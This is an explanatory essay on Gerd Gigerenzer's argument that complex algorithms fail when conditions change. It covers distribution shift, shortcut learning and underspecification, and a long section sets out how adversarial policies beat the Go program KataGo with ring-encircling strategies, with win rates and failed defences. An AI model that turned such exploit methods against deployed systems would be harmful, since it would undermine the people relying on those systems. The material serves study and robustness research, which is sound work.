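# Gigerenzer's critique of AI: why statistical algorithms fail when conditions change

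## Training data, test data and distribution shift

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, studies heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. His stable-world principle holds that complex algorithms, which extract their own rules from very large data sets, do well only when future conditions resemble those data. Chess and Go meet this condition because their rules never change. Gigerenzer (2023) argues in *Psychological AI* that where the condition is not met, as with the spread of influenza or the behaviour of a defendant awaiting trial, a simple rule often predicts as well as a complex one and sometimes better.

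Gigerenzer illustrates the point with two stories about image recognition. In one, a program built to find tanks in photographs had learned to recognize the weather instead. In the other, a neural network (a program made of layers of simple computing units, which learns from examples) labels a pattern of yellow stripes a school bus. Few machine-learning researchers deny that such errors occur, but many deny that they follow from the nature of the algorithms. Some blame badly collected data and lax testing, which engineers can fix. Others expect that a model trained on broad enough data will seldom meet anything truly new. The dispute is about a mismatch between the cases a program learned from and the cases it is later given. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift and can describe it fairly exactly.

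### How a classifier learns, and how engineers check it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several labels, such as "tank" or "no tank". Nobody writes down the rule by which it does this. Engineers collect examples, people attach the correct label to each, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until the answers match the labels as closely as possible. A loss function, l, puts a figure on "closely": it gives each answer a penalty, large for a bad answer and small for a good one. Training pushes down the average penalty over the n examples,

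(1/n) · [ l(f(x₁), y₁) + … + l(f(xₙ), yₙ) ],

where x₁ is the first input, y₁ its label and f(x₁) the classifier's answer. Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. What engineers really want to reduce is the risk proper, the expected penalty over the whole population of cases. They never have the whole population, so they work with the sample and hope that the two agree.

A program's performance on its training data may be very different from its performance on new data. A program could store every training photograph with its label and look up the answer whenever it saw the same photograph again. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that such a program would be perfect on the training set but might have to guess at random on anything else. A high score on the training examples is therefore no evidence that a program has learned anything general.

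Engineers set some labelled examples aside before training, usually at random, and score the finished classifier on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. If n test cases are drawn at random from a population, the measured error rate varies around the true one with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n). With 2,500 test cases that is one percentage point. With 10,000 it is half a point, so the measured error rate is within one point of the true one about 95% of the time. If researchers keep choosing new models by their scores on the same test set, those scores gradually become less reliable, because the choices begin to fit the set's peculiarities. For one classifier and one fresh test set, the estimate is sound, but it applies only to the population that supplied the test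 cases.

### A flaw that both halves share

A random split deliberately puts the same kinds of cases in the training and test sets, so a held-out test cannot reveal a flaw that affects the entire collection. If an irrelevant feature separates the tank pictures from the others, it also separates them in the test set, and a classifier that has learned that feature will pass.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes two cases from industry. A company that wanted to build self-driving cars trained a roadside detector partly on pictures from a video-game engine. The detector worked very well on test pictures from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture and the detector had learned that texture. In the second case, a start-up wanted to develop a blood test for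 a disease of older men. It had blood from sick patients, but healthy older men are hard to recruit, so it asked university students to donate. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, drinking and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Some of the textbook's writers advised the start-up and told it that ordinary methods were unlikely to correct for these differences. The chapter names neither company and gives no scores, so both cases are anecdotal.

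This kind of failure is easy to reproduce on purpose. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the shapes were moved around, it did no better than random guessing. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The network had learned to go by position. People would go by shape, but nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right rule, and testing on pictures with the same layout can't reveal which of the three the network learned. The rule also depends on the network's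 design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used position in this way.

### Three ways for the world to differ from the data

The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of input x and label y among the cases that supplied the training examples. Q(x, y) gives the same probabilities for the cases the classifier is used on. A held-out test estimates the error under P, but the people who rely on the classifier are affected by its error under Q. The test score also applies to the classifier in use if P and Q are equal, but if they differ, the score by itself guarantees nothing about the error in use.

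If P and Q may differ in any way whatever, the problem has no solution. Imagine that exactly the same animals keep turning up in front of the camera, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. No classifier could discover this from the pictures. Theorists therefore ask what happens when one part of the distribution changes and another part holds still. Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

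P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

P(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x | y) is the probability of an input given the label. Each of the three standard kinds of distribution shift changes one factor of the joint distribution P(x, y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label stays the same, so P(x) · P(y | x) becomes Q(x) · P(y | x). For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs might be used on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the classifier may fail because it learned the relationship only for inputs like its training examples, which included no cartoons.

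In label shift, the labels become more or less common, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, so P(y) · P(x | y) becomes Q(y) · P(x | y). For example, flu causes the same symptoms in July as in January, but far fewer people have it. This kind of shift can make a test's positive results much less reliable. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, nine in ten positive results are correct. In a group where one person in a hundred is sick, only about one in twelve is correct, even though the test and the disease are the same.

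In concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the relationship between inputs and labels changes, so P(x) · P(y | x) becomes P(x) · Q(y | x). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news articles into local and world news. The same article can be local news for a newspaper in one city and world news for a newspaper on another continent.

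According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), engineers can often partly correct for a change in P(x) or P(y) because something in the process remains stable, whereas under concept shift the learned link between features and outcomes is out of date. Shifts can also occur in combination. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) covers the case in which covariate and label shift follow one another, and it notes the criticism that assuming either alone is too narrow for common tasks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses the division into covariate, label and concept shift for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

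Gigerenzer distinguishes out-of-sample prediction from out-of-population prediction. Out-of-sample prediction, which a held-out test measures, concerns unseen cases from the same population as the training data. Out-of-population prediction concerns cases from another population, place or time, as when doctors use an algorithm in hospitals other than the one where it was developed. Gigerenzer reserves the phrase "real prediction" for forecasting the future under uncertainty, which he counts as out-of-population. In his view, out-of-sample tests create an artificially small world by repeatedly sampling from one population.

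The two vocabularies mostly translate into each other, since out-of-sample means testing under P and out-of-population means testing under some Q that may well differ from it. They differ in that writing down Q assumes the new situation has definite probabilities, even if nobody knows them yet. Gigerenzer distinguishes risk, where all outcomes and their probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not and may change unexpectedly. He holds that nobody can meaningfully construct a probability distribution under uncertainty, so on his view the assumption behind Q does not always hold.

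### Two hundred photographs

The tank story is a good exercise even if it is a legend, as Geirhos and colleagues call it. Suppose an army has 100 photographs with a tank and 100 without. Because of how the photography happened to be scheduled, 95 of the tank pictures show a cloudy sky and 95 of the others show a sunny sky. A weather rule answers "tank" whenever the sky is cloudy. A shape rule uses the vehicle's outline, which is harder to make out, and is right 90% of the time in any weather.

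| Photographs | As collected | Weather unrelated to tanks | Answer of the weather rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, cloudy | 95 | 50 | right |
| Tank, sunny | 5 | 50 | wrong |
| No tank, sunny | 95 | 50 | right |
| No tank, cloudy | 5 | 50 | wrong |
| **Score of the weather rule** | 190 of 200 (95%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | |
| **Score of the shape rule** | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | |

If 40 photographs are set aside for testing, in exactly the same proportions as the full set, the 160 training photographs contain 76 cloudy tanks, 4 sunny tanks, 76 sunny empty scenes and 4 cloudy empty scenes. The weather rule gets 152 of them right and the shape rule 144, so a procedure that minimizes errors picks the weather rule. That rule also scores higher on the 40 test photographs, 38 against 36, so the worse rule is chosen even though everyone has followed good practice.

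More photographs from the same shoot would not help. On a test set of 40, the shape rule could by chance have scored higher than the weather rule. On a test set of 20,000 it almost certainly would not, so extra data only makes the wrong choice more likely. Letting the classifier use both cues does not help either. If the shape rule's mistakes are unrelated to the weather, the weather is the better guide whenever the two cues disagree, because its odds of being right are 19 to 1 and the shape rule's are 9 to 1. The combination that performs best on the collected photographs therefore always gives the same answer as the weather rule.

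Then the army takes its classifier somewhere else, where tanks appear as often in sunshine as under cloud. The weather rule's accuracy drops to 50%, while the shape rule's stays at 90%. Even a much smaller change can matter, because the weather rule's accuracy always equals the share of photographs in which the sky fits the old pattern. Once that share drops below 90%, the weather rule does worse than the shape rule. The original photographs already showed this weakness, but the average over all 200 hid it. On the ten that broke the pattern, the weather rule got none right, while the shape rule would be expected to get nine.

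Which of the three shifts this is depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole photograph, it is covariate shift, because a picture with a tank in it is a tank picture before and after, and only the mix of pictures has changed. If the input is the sky alone, which is all the weather rule uses, it is concept shift, because the probability of a tank given clouds has fallen from 95% to 50%. The situation looks less hopeless when the input is the whole photograph, because a rule exists that works in both places, although nothing in the scoring favoured it.

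### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

The cloudy sky is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. A classifier that relies on a shortcut does well on held-out cases from the same source but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label.

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Usually the designer alters an ordinary picture slightly, often too little for a person to notice.

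A shortcut arises by accident from the data and affects every case in which the cue misleads. An adversarial example is a single input that someone made deliberately. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) makes clear that the manipulation need not be invisible. One of its illustrations is a conspicuous patch that makes a classifier label images a toaster. Usage varies, but *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an adversary supplied, whatever it looks like.

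Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because the tiny changes act on patterns that predict the label well in the data but that people cannot see. An enemy who knew about the weather rule could exploit it without altering any pixels, by waiting for a sunny day.

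## Gigerenzer's argument: complex algorithms need a stable world

A classifier that sorts tanks by the weather has learned from too narrow a range of photographs, and many engineers would respond by collecting better ones. Gigerenzer thinks that for some problems no data set is broad enough. His reason predates today's classifiers and comes from decision theory, where economists and statisticians had long argued about which problems can be solved by calculation. He presented the argument to general readers in his 2022 book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*.

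### Where the argument comes from

Gigerenzer studied psychology and statistics at LMU Munich and paid his way as a jazz musician. In an interview with the university, *The walls of the foyer were a riot of colors* (2025), he says that no calculation could have settled his choice between music and science. He is now director emeritus at the Max Planck Institute and heads the Harding Center for Risk Literacy at the University of Potsdam.

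Gigerenzer has spent much of his career in a dispute about human reasoning, and he gives his own account of it in *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024). In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared people's judgements with the rules of logic and probability, found that they often disagreed, and attributed this to flaws in human reasoning. Gigerenzer argues that those rules fit only a narrow class of problems, and that many supposed biases are sensible ways of handling other problems.

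Gigerenzer makes the same argument about AI, with a computer as the ideal reasoner. If perfect calculation is the wrong model of good judgement for people, a machine that calculates faster does not automatically judge better. He disagrees with Kahneman, who advised replacing humans by algorithms "whenever possible". In *From the Page*, an excerpt from the book, Gigerenzer (2025) cites him as an example of researchers who see no limits to AI. He also disagrees with people who fear a superintelligence, because they too assume that algorithms will end up knowing better than humans.

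### The argument in five steps

1. Risk differs from uncertainty, a line that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. A roulette player faces risk, and a firm that launches a new kind of product faces uncertainty.

2. Calculation belongs in small worlds. The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the theory of rational choice its axioms, described a decision by a pair (S, C). S is the set of all future states, and C is the set of all consequences that one's actions could have in them. If someone knows both sets completely, she is in a small world. If she also knows the probabilities, she faces risk. If she does not, as with a die that may be loaded, she faces ambiguity. In a large world nobody knows S and C completely, or they change in unexpected ways.

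3. In a large world no meaningful probability distribution exists. Probabilities over states have to add up to 1, and nobody can divide 1 among states that nobody can name. Gigerenzer says that this rules out subjective probabilities as well. Savage himself thought it "ridiculous" to apply his theory to something as ordinary as planning a picnic.

4. Hence the stable-world principle, that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations. Human intelligence, by contrast, evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce.

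5. More data and more computing power do not remove the limit. They help to find the best answer to a well-posed problem, but they cannot turn a large world into a small one.

The picnic shows why step 3 matters. Savage's theory recommends the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each consequence multiplied by the probability of the state that leads to it, summed over all states. Suppose a family lists two states, rain and sunshine, and works out that the picnic is worth +10 on average. Now let q be the probability of everything they did not list, such as a car accident on the way. The true value is

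(1 − q) · 10 + q · (average value of the unlisted states).

If q is 1% and the unlisted states are worth −50 on average, the picnic is still worth 9.4. If they are worth −5,000, it is worth about −40 and the family should stay at home. A supporter of Savage's theory could add a state called "something else" with a probability of 1%, so that the probabilities again add up to 1, but the calculation would then rest on an invented number, because nobody knows what value to give that state.

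The move from step 3 to step 4 is less secure. Savage was writing about choosing between actions, whereas a learning program fits a rule to past cases. This doesn't require a list of states, only that the same process keeps generating the cases.

Savage put chess, like the picnic, among the things to which his theory does not apply, since nobody can calculate the best move. Gigerenzer puts it among the stable worlds where algorithms excel. He is aware of the difference and calls chess well-defined but intractable, meaning that the rules give all its states but no computer can work through them. Programs win at chess anyway, without ever finding the optimum, so the impossibility of an optimal solution cannot be why algorithms fail elsewhere. Unlike a picnic, chess offers an endless supply of practice cases under rules that never change. Gigerenzer's argument therefore depends mainly on stability,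 and Savage's sets add less to it than the order of the steps suggests.

Step 5 also contains two separate claims. In Fractal's interview *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, Gigerenzer says that Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of dividing money optimally among investments, but split his own retirement savings equally. The optimal method needs an estimate of every investment's average return and variance, and of the covariance of every pair. For 50 investments that makes 50 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,325 estimates, each with its own error, whereas the equal split needs none. Gigerenzer adds that studies, which he does not name in the interview, found the equal split could earn more.

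However, estimation errors would also occur in a perfectly stable market if the records were short, and longer records would shrink them. Data cannot fix the other part of the problem, which is that next year's market may not behave like the one in the records.

### What he says in support

Gigerenzer's best-known supporting claim is that a deep neural network is a sophisticated version of regression, the statistical technique of fitting a formula to data points. He makes this claim in *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about the book, and says that anyone who understands it understands that such a network will never turn into a superintelligence. He compares the network with a car, which would go faster with a million horsepower but would still be a car. He also told Fractal that more computing power makes algorithms faster but not smarter.

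He also holds that evolution equipped people for uncertainty. They rely on a toolbox of heuristics, such as attending to the most recent event, going by what they recognize, trusting others and imitating them. In a talk summarized in CARTA's *Common Sense and AI* (2023), he adds common sense to the toolbox, meaning intuitive psychology, intuitive physics and intuitive sociality. Common sense needs only limited experience. A child who has seen one or a few American school buses recognizes the others, he says, while a deep network needs thousands of pictures.

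The claim about learning from few examples applies to a child recognizing buses but not to a physician judging chest pain. Gigerenzer told LMU that intuition works best in someone with a lot of experience in the field, and in *Risikokompetenz*, a 2026 Swiss interview, he says that following one's first impulse works for experts but not for novices. The speed at which children learn is therefore not much help to a hospital deciding whether to trust a doctor over a program.

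Gigerenzer's evidence also doesn't always favour people over machines. He told Behavioral Scientist that courts should keep their "fingers off" algorithms that predict reoffending and should train experts instead. Yet he reports with approval that a score using just two features predicted which defendants would miss their court dates better than professional judges did. Missing a court date and committing a new crime are different outcomes, but both are human behaviour under uncertainty. His book is subtitled "Why Human Intelligence Still Beats Algorithms", but his research most directly supports the claim that simple algorithms can match or beat complex ones.

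### What he concedes, and what he advises

Gigerenzer grants that complex algorithms beat people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, that large data sets work well for prediction in astronomy, and that AI suits routine industrial tasks. Other researchers found that the patterns that simple heuristics exploit are common in the computer game *Tetris*, and that using these patterns speeds up learning. Because *Tetris* has fixed rules, he admits that psychological heuristics may be useful in more places than he had assumed.

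Gigerenzer advises anyone offered an AI product to ask first whether the situation is stable or uncertain. If it is uncertain, he recommends avoiding current AI and solving the problem oneself. He does not think machines will always be useless under uncertainty, and he wants engineers to build heuristics, causal thinking and intuitive physics into them.

BCG Henderson Institute's *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World with Gerd Gigerenzer* reports his view that changing the context in which people use AI, or improving their skills, may often help more than improving the technology. For example, he expects cars to be automated in restricted areas that cities make predictable enough.

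### Language models

Large language models are the hardest recent case for the stable-world principle, because people use them for almost everything, including many tasks that are neither well-defined nor stable. In 2023 Gigerenzer described models such as GPT-4 as "basically counting" which passages of words follow which others. This description is loose. Most twenty-word passages have appeared only once or never, so a program that only counted would have no data for nearly any request. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model so that what it learns from one passage carries over to others. The dispute is about how far that learning carries over.

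His core view has hardly changed since. In August 2025 he told LMU that ChatGPT is "a statistical machine". In El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* he says that language models work by correlations between words and that this is not understanding. The 2026 interview opens with his old distinction between calculable risks, where logic and statistics help, and uncertainty, which calls for intuition and heuristics.

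El Podcast's notes list translation, next to chess, as a place where AI works. That is a sensible concession, but it stretches the principle, because translation is a large world by the definition in step 2. It has no complete rule book, most sentences are new, and nobody could list everything people may want to say. Gigerenzer could reply that translation is stable, though not well-defined, because the relation between, say, French and English changes slowly. The reply is fair, but it means that a complex algorithm can suit an open-ended task as long as the underlying pattern holds. Many other language tasks might qualify on the same ground, and the principle gives no way to identify them in advance.

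The other difference is in what he worries about. According to El Podcast's summary, he argues that fear of job-stealing robots is often misplaced. In the 2026 interview, he warns that AI could replace jobs faster and more widely than earlier technologies did, possibly causing social tension and violence. The two statements are compatible if firms replace people with programs that do the work badly. He seems to mean something like this, since he warns that companies that stop training experts will notice an algorithm's mistakes only after the damage is done. His view of superintelligence has not changed. He told LMU that the real danger comes from the very rich people who control AI, and gave the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, which contradicted a claim of Musk's about South Africa one day and affirmed it the next.

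### Can anyone tell beforehand that a world is stable?

The advice to keep AI out of unstable situations is useful only to someone who can recognize them in time. If the only sign of instability is an algorithm's failure, the principle can never be proved wrong, because every success is taken as evidence of a stable world and every failure as evidence of an unstable one. Gigerenzer sometimes comes close to reasoning this way, as when he told Behavioral Scientist that Google had tried to predict the flu and failed, and that the flu is "an unstable object".

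In the same interview he says that algorithms do badly where human behaviour is involved or where one has to predict the future. One can check for both in advance, but they also cover tasks that algorithms do well. Translation involves human behaviour, and astronomers predict the future, where he agrees that big data help.

One of his thought experiments suggests a better test. A parent must choose whether a child should swim in a river or climb trees. Among many hundred children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen from trees. Yesterday a crocodile in the river ate a neighbour's child. By the totals, the river is still far safer, with two accidents against twelve. But any sensible parent would choose the trees, because the crocodile shows that conditions in the river have changed.

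The parent can tell this by knowing that crocodiles stay where they have found food, which the accident records do not show. If the neighbour had instead reported that her new Volvo had broken down, the same parent would be right to trust the long-run figures for Volvos. So people can sometimes tell beforehand whether a situation is stable if they know something about what produces the data, but neither a person nor a program can tell from the data alone.

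Such knowledge also goes out of date. Google's engineers took the reasonable precaution of testing their flu program on a later season than the ones they had trained it on, but then the swine flu of 2009 arrived outside the usual flu season. Stability is also a matter of degree and time span. A pattern may hold for next week and fail for next year, so a yes-or-no answer about whether the world is stable is too simple.

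Gigerenzer calls the principle a "first answer", not a finished theory, and he proposes a routine that does not depend on recognizing stability. Engineers should first build a simple algorithm that users can understand, and then accept a complex one only if it is substantially more accurate. This guards well against needless complexity but less well against change, because the comparison still uses data from before the change. The complex algorithm may win for the same reason that the weather rule beat the shape rule. After a change, the simple algorithm's advantage is that people can see which assumption no longer holds and correct it.

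### What a regression can compute

Gigerenzer is right that training a neural network is a form of regression. Whether this limits what the trained network can do is a mathematical question, and a small example answers part of it. Suppose we want a formula that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Ordinary linear regression fits a formula of the form a + b·x₁ + c·x₂. Getting the right answer when both inputs are 0 requires a = 0, and getting it when only one input is 1 then requires b = c = 1. But when both inputs are 1, the formula gives 2 instead of 0. No linear regression can do the task, however much data it has.

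A network with two hidden units can:

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The formula gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The similar formula 1 − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, and engineers can build every digital circuit out of copies of that operation. A large enough network can therefore reproduce any circuit of fixed size. "Regression" describes how the numbers get their values and places almost no limit on what the network can compute, although training isn't guaranteed to find the right numbers.

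The car comparison is therefore circular. More horsepower changes only a car's speed, whereas adding units to a network changes which functions it can represent. Go, which Gigerenzer concedes, is also a problem for his argument. The leading programs contain a network that learns by regression in his sense. It learns to match the moves that a longer search has picked out and to predict who will win. Because the search finds better moves than the network alone, each round of fitting has better targets than the last, and the resulting program plays far better than any human.

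His best reply is to give up the claim about what a regression can be and keep the claim about what it learns. Suppose a network sees only the first three of the four cases above. The formula x₁ + x₂ fits all three and gives 2 for the missing case. The rule "1 if either input is 1" also fits and gives 1. The intended rule fits too and gives 0. As with the stars and moons, the data don't determine which rule is right. A larger network or more computing power does not help, because the network can still represent all three rules. This is a serious point, but it restates the stable-world principle that a learner is reliable only on cases its data cover, and calling the learner a regression adds nothing to it. Whether broad enough training can cover most cases is an empirical question.

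### Go: fixed rules and a beaten program

Go has fixed rules, so complex algorithms should be at their most reliable there. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and succeeded with policies that did not play Go well.

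KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, its network proposes promising moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. While searching, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's response to a position, but it could not see the network's internal numbers. It started from random play and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then strong ones with more search.

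The first adversary lured KataGo into passing and letting the game end while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a new adversary against the protected program, and it found a worse weakness. According to the researchers' website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds the ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo doesn't detect that the ring is in danger. It typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and no special protection. Training the adversary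 took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The same adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and used its strategy without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would practically never lose to anyone.

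Extra computing power helped KataGo only somewhat. With a million visits per move it still lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72%. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times the search used in the original test, and takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. This result strongly illustrates step 5 of Gigerenzer's argument, and it comes from Go, which is on his list of stable worlds.

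KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the practice games from positions with such rings. This nearly eliminated losses to the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more systematically. First, they attacked later versions of KataGo that had continued training on ring positions. Second, they ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. Third, they changed the type of network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, judged the safety of groups by a local rule that failed for large ones. The researchers therefore trained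 a Go program to the level of top human players using a vision transformer, a design without that restriction.

| Program attacked | New attack | Attacker's wins | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice with rings | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024, after practice with rings | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 42% | 65,536 |
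| The same program | Ring found by a newly trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks require more computing. The newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Each defended program still lost regularly to some new attack, though, and the attacks generally took far less computing than the program they beat. To a human player the various rings look much alike and are equally easy to handle. Changing the network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, because an opponent that plays the same way seldom steers the game into positions that both misjudge.

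KataGo trained on one mix of positions in self-play and faced another against the adversary. The correct evaluation of each position stayed the same, so this distribution shift is a covariate shift. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and practice can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Fixed rules keep the correct evaluations fixed, but they do not determine which positions an opponent will produce, so a stable game does not guarantee safety. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo widely since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of these weaknesses.

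Gigerenzer can answer that he never promised safety. His principle is that complex algorithms work *best* in stable worlds, and KataGo still beats every human who plays ordinary Go. He can add that an opponent who looks for weaknesses is a source of uncertainty, so Go against such an opponent is no longer a stable world. But then the principle loses its standard example, and any task in which someone gains from the program's mistakes also becomes unstable, from spam filtering to spotting tanks. He may accept these consequences. Amateurs deal with the ring easily, which also fits his view that human understanding differs from a network's, even when the network plays far better.

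The result gives less support to his claim that human judgement copes where algorithms fail. People used KataGo for three years without finding the weakness, which was eventually found by another learning program. Adversarial attacks also differ from some other kinds of unexpected change. The attackers could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked and adapt their play to its weak points, whereas a flu virus does not adapt to exploit the program that forecasts it. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is so hard to achieve in a game as closed as Go, it will be harder in open-ended settings, and that seems right for settings with a determined opponent.

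They do not regard the problem as hopeless, either. Learning to resist any one known attack took little computing, so they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap. The obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing in their nine rounds as learning to resist them.

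## The view that shortcuts are faults of data and testing, and can be repaired

Many machine-learning researchers accept nearly everything Gigerenzer says about how classifiers fail but reject his conclusion. They argue that if a classifier sorts tanks by the weather, the fault lies in how its makers trained and tested it. The makers collected photographs in which the weather predicted the answer, then kept the rule that scored best on more photographs of the same kind. On this view, the same program would have learned the shape of a tank if the makers had used other photographs or another way of scoring. Researchers have tested this claim, mostly on data sets in which they planted the shortcut themselves, and it holds up well as long as someone knows what the shortcut is.

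### Several rules, one score

A shortcut can pass a held-out test, as the position rule for stars and moons did. Geirhos and colleagues think that animals and people take shortcuts too. In one anecdote, based on a colleague's recollection, laboratory rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling subtle colours apart, although rats have very poor colour vision. They were in fact smelling the paint. Similarly, a student who memorises a chapter may do better on a multiple-choice exam than one who understands it. Both cases call for a better test, and neither is taken to show that rats or students can't learn. If learners of all kinds take shortcuts, then shortcuts are weak evidence of a defect specific to algorithms.

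D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, distinguish two cases in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Sometimes the collected data favour the wrong rule, as with the 200 tank photographs. In other cases the right and wrong rules score equally well, and the procedure returns one or the other by accident, as with the stars and moons. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified.

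Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and only that difference can be estimated from early case counts. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, doubling about every three and a half days. Then β = 0.6 with D = 2.5 fits perfectly, and so does β = 0.3 with D = 10. But the first pair implies that about 6% of the population is infected at the peak, and the second about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so the disease never changed, yet their forecasts differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

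This is awkward for the stable-world principle, because here a forecast fails even though the world is stable. It is equally awkward for anyone who hopes an algorithm will solve the problem from the data alone. Epidemiologists deal with the problem by using other evidence, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They built 1,000 scores, all simple linear models, that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a score can use any one of a cluster, and each of the 1,000 used a different selection. All did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on people whom the study classed as non-British, and a score's rank on the British test barely predicted its rank on the other (the correlation was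 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the starting values and the order of the examples. All 50 scored about 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers compared near-identical models like these on stress tests, which each check one specific behaviour, in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In every field, the arbitrary choices affected how well a model did on the stress tests.

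An engineer can stress-test a model by scoring each subgroup separately, by using data that differ from the training data in some known respect, or by changing one thing in an input, such as the sky behind a tank, and checking whether the answer changes. Where a procedure is underspecified, some of the models that score equally well may already behave as they should, and the engineer can use these tests to choose one without losing ordinary accuracy. Where the data favour the wrong rule, she has to give up some of that accuracy.

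### Why training settles on the easiest cue

Training favors some of the rules that fit the data over others. Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, and makes the largest changes to the parameters that lower it fastest.

Suppose a small classifier adds up two cues, the sky and the outline. Each is positive for a tank and negative for an empty field, and both are always right in the training photos. The sky cue has strength 10, because brightness is easy to read off the pixels, and the outline cue has strength 1. The score for a tank is then 10a + b, where a and b are learned weights that start at zero. A change in a affects the score ten times as much as the same change in b, so gradient descent moves a ten times as fast, and a always equals 10b. The sky therefore contributes 100b to the score and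 the outline only b. If the army then meets a tank in sunshine, the sky cue is negative and outweighs the outline by a hundred to one, so the classifier reports an empty field.

Longer training does not correct this. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, shrinks as the score grows, and so does its push on the parameters. At a score of 5, the push is about a seventy-fifth of what it was at the start. The classifier already labels every training photograph correctly, so little is left to make it learn more about outlines.

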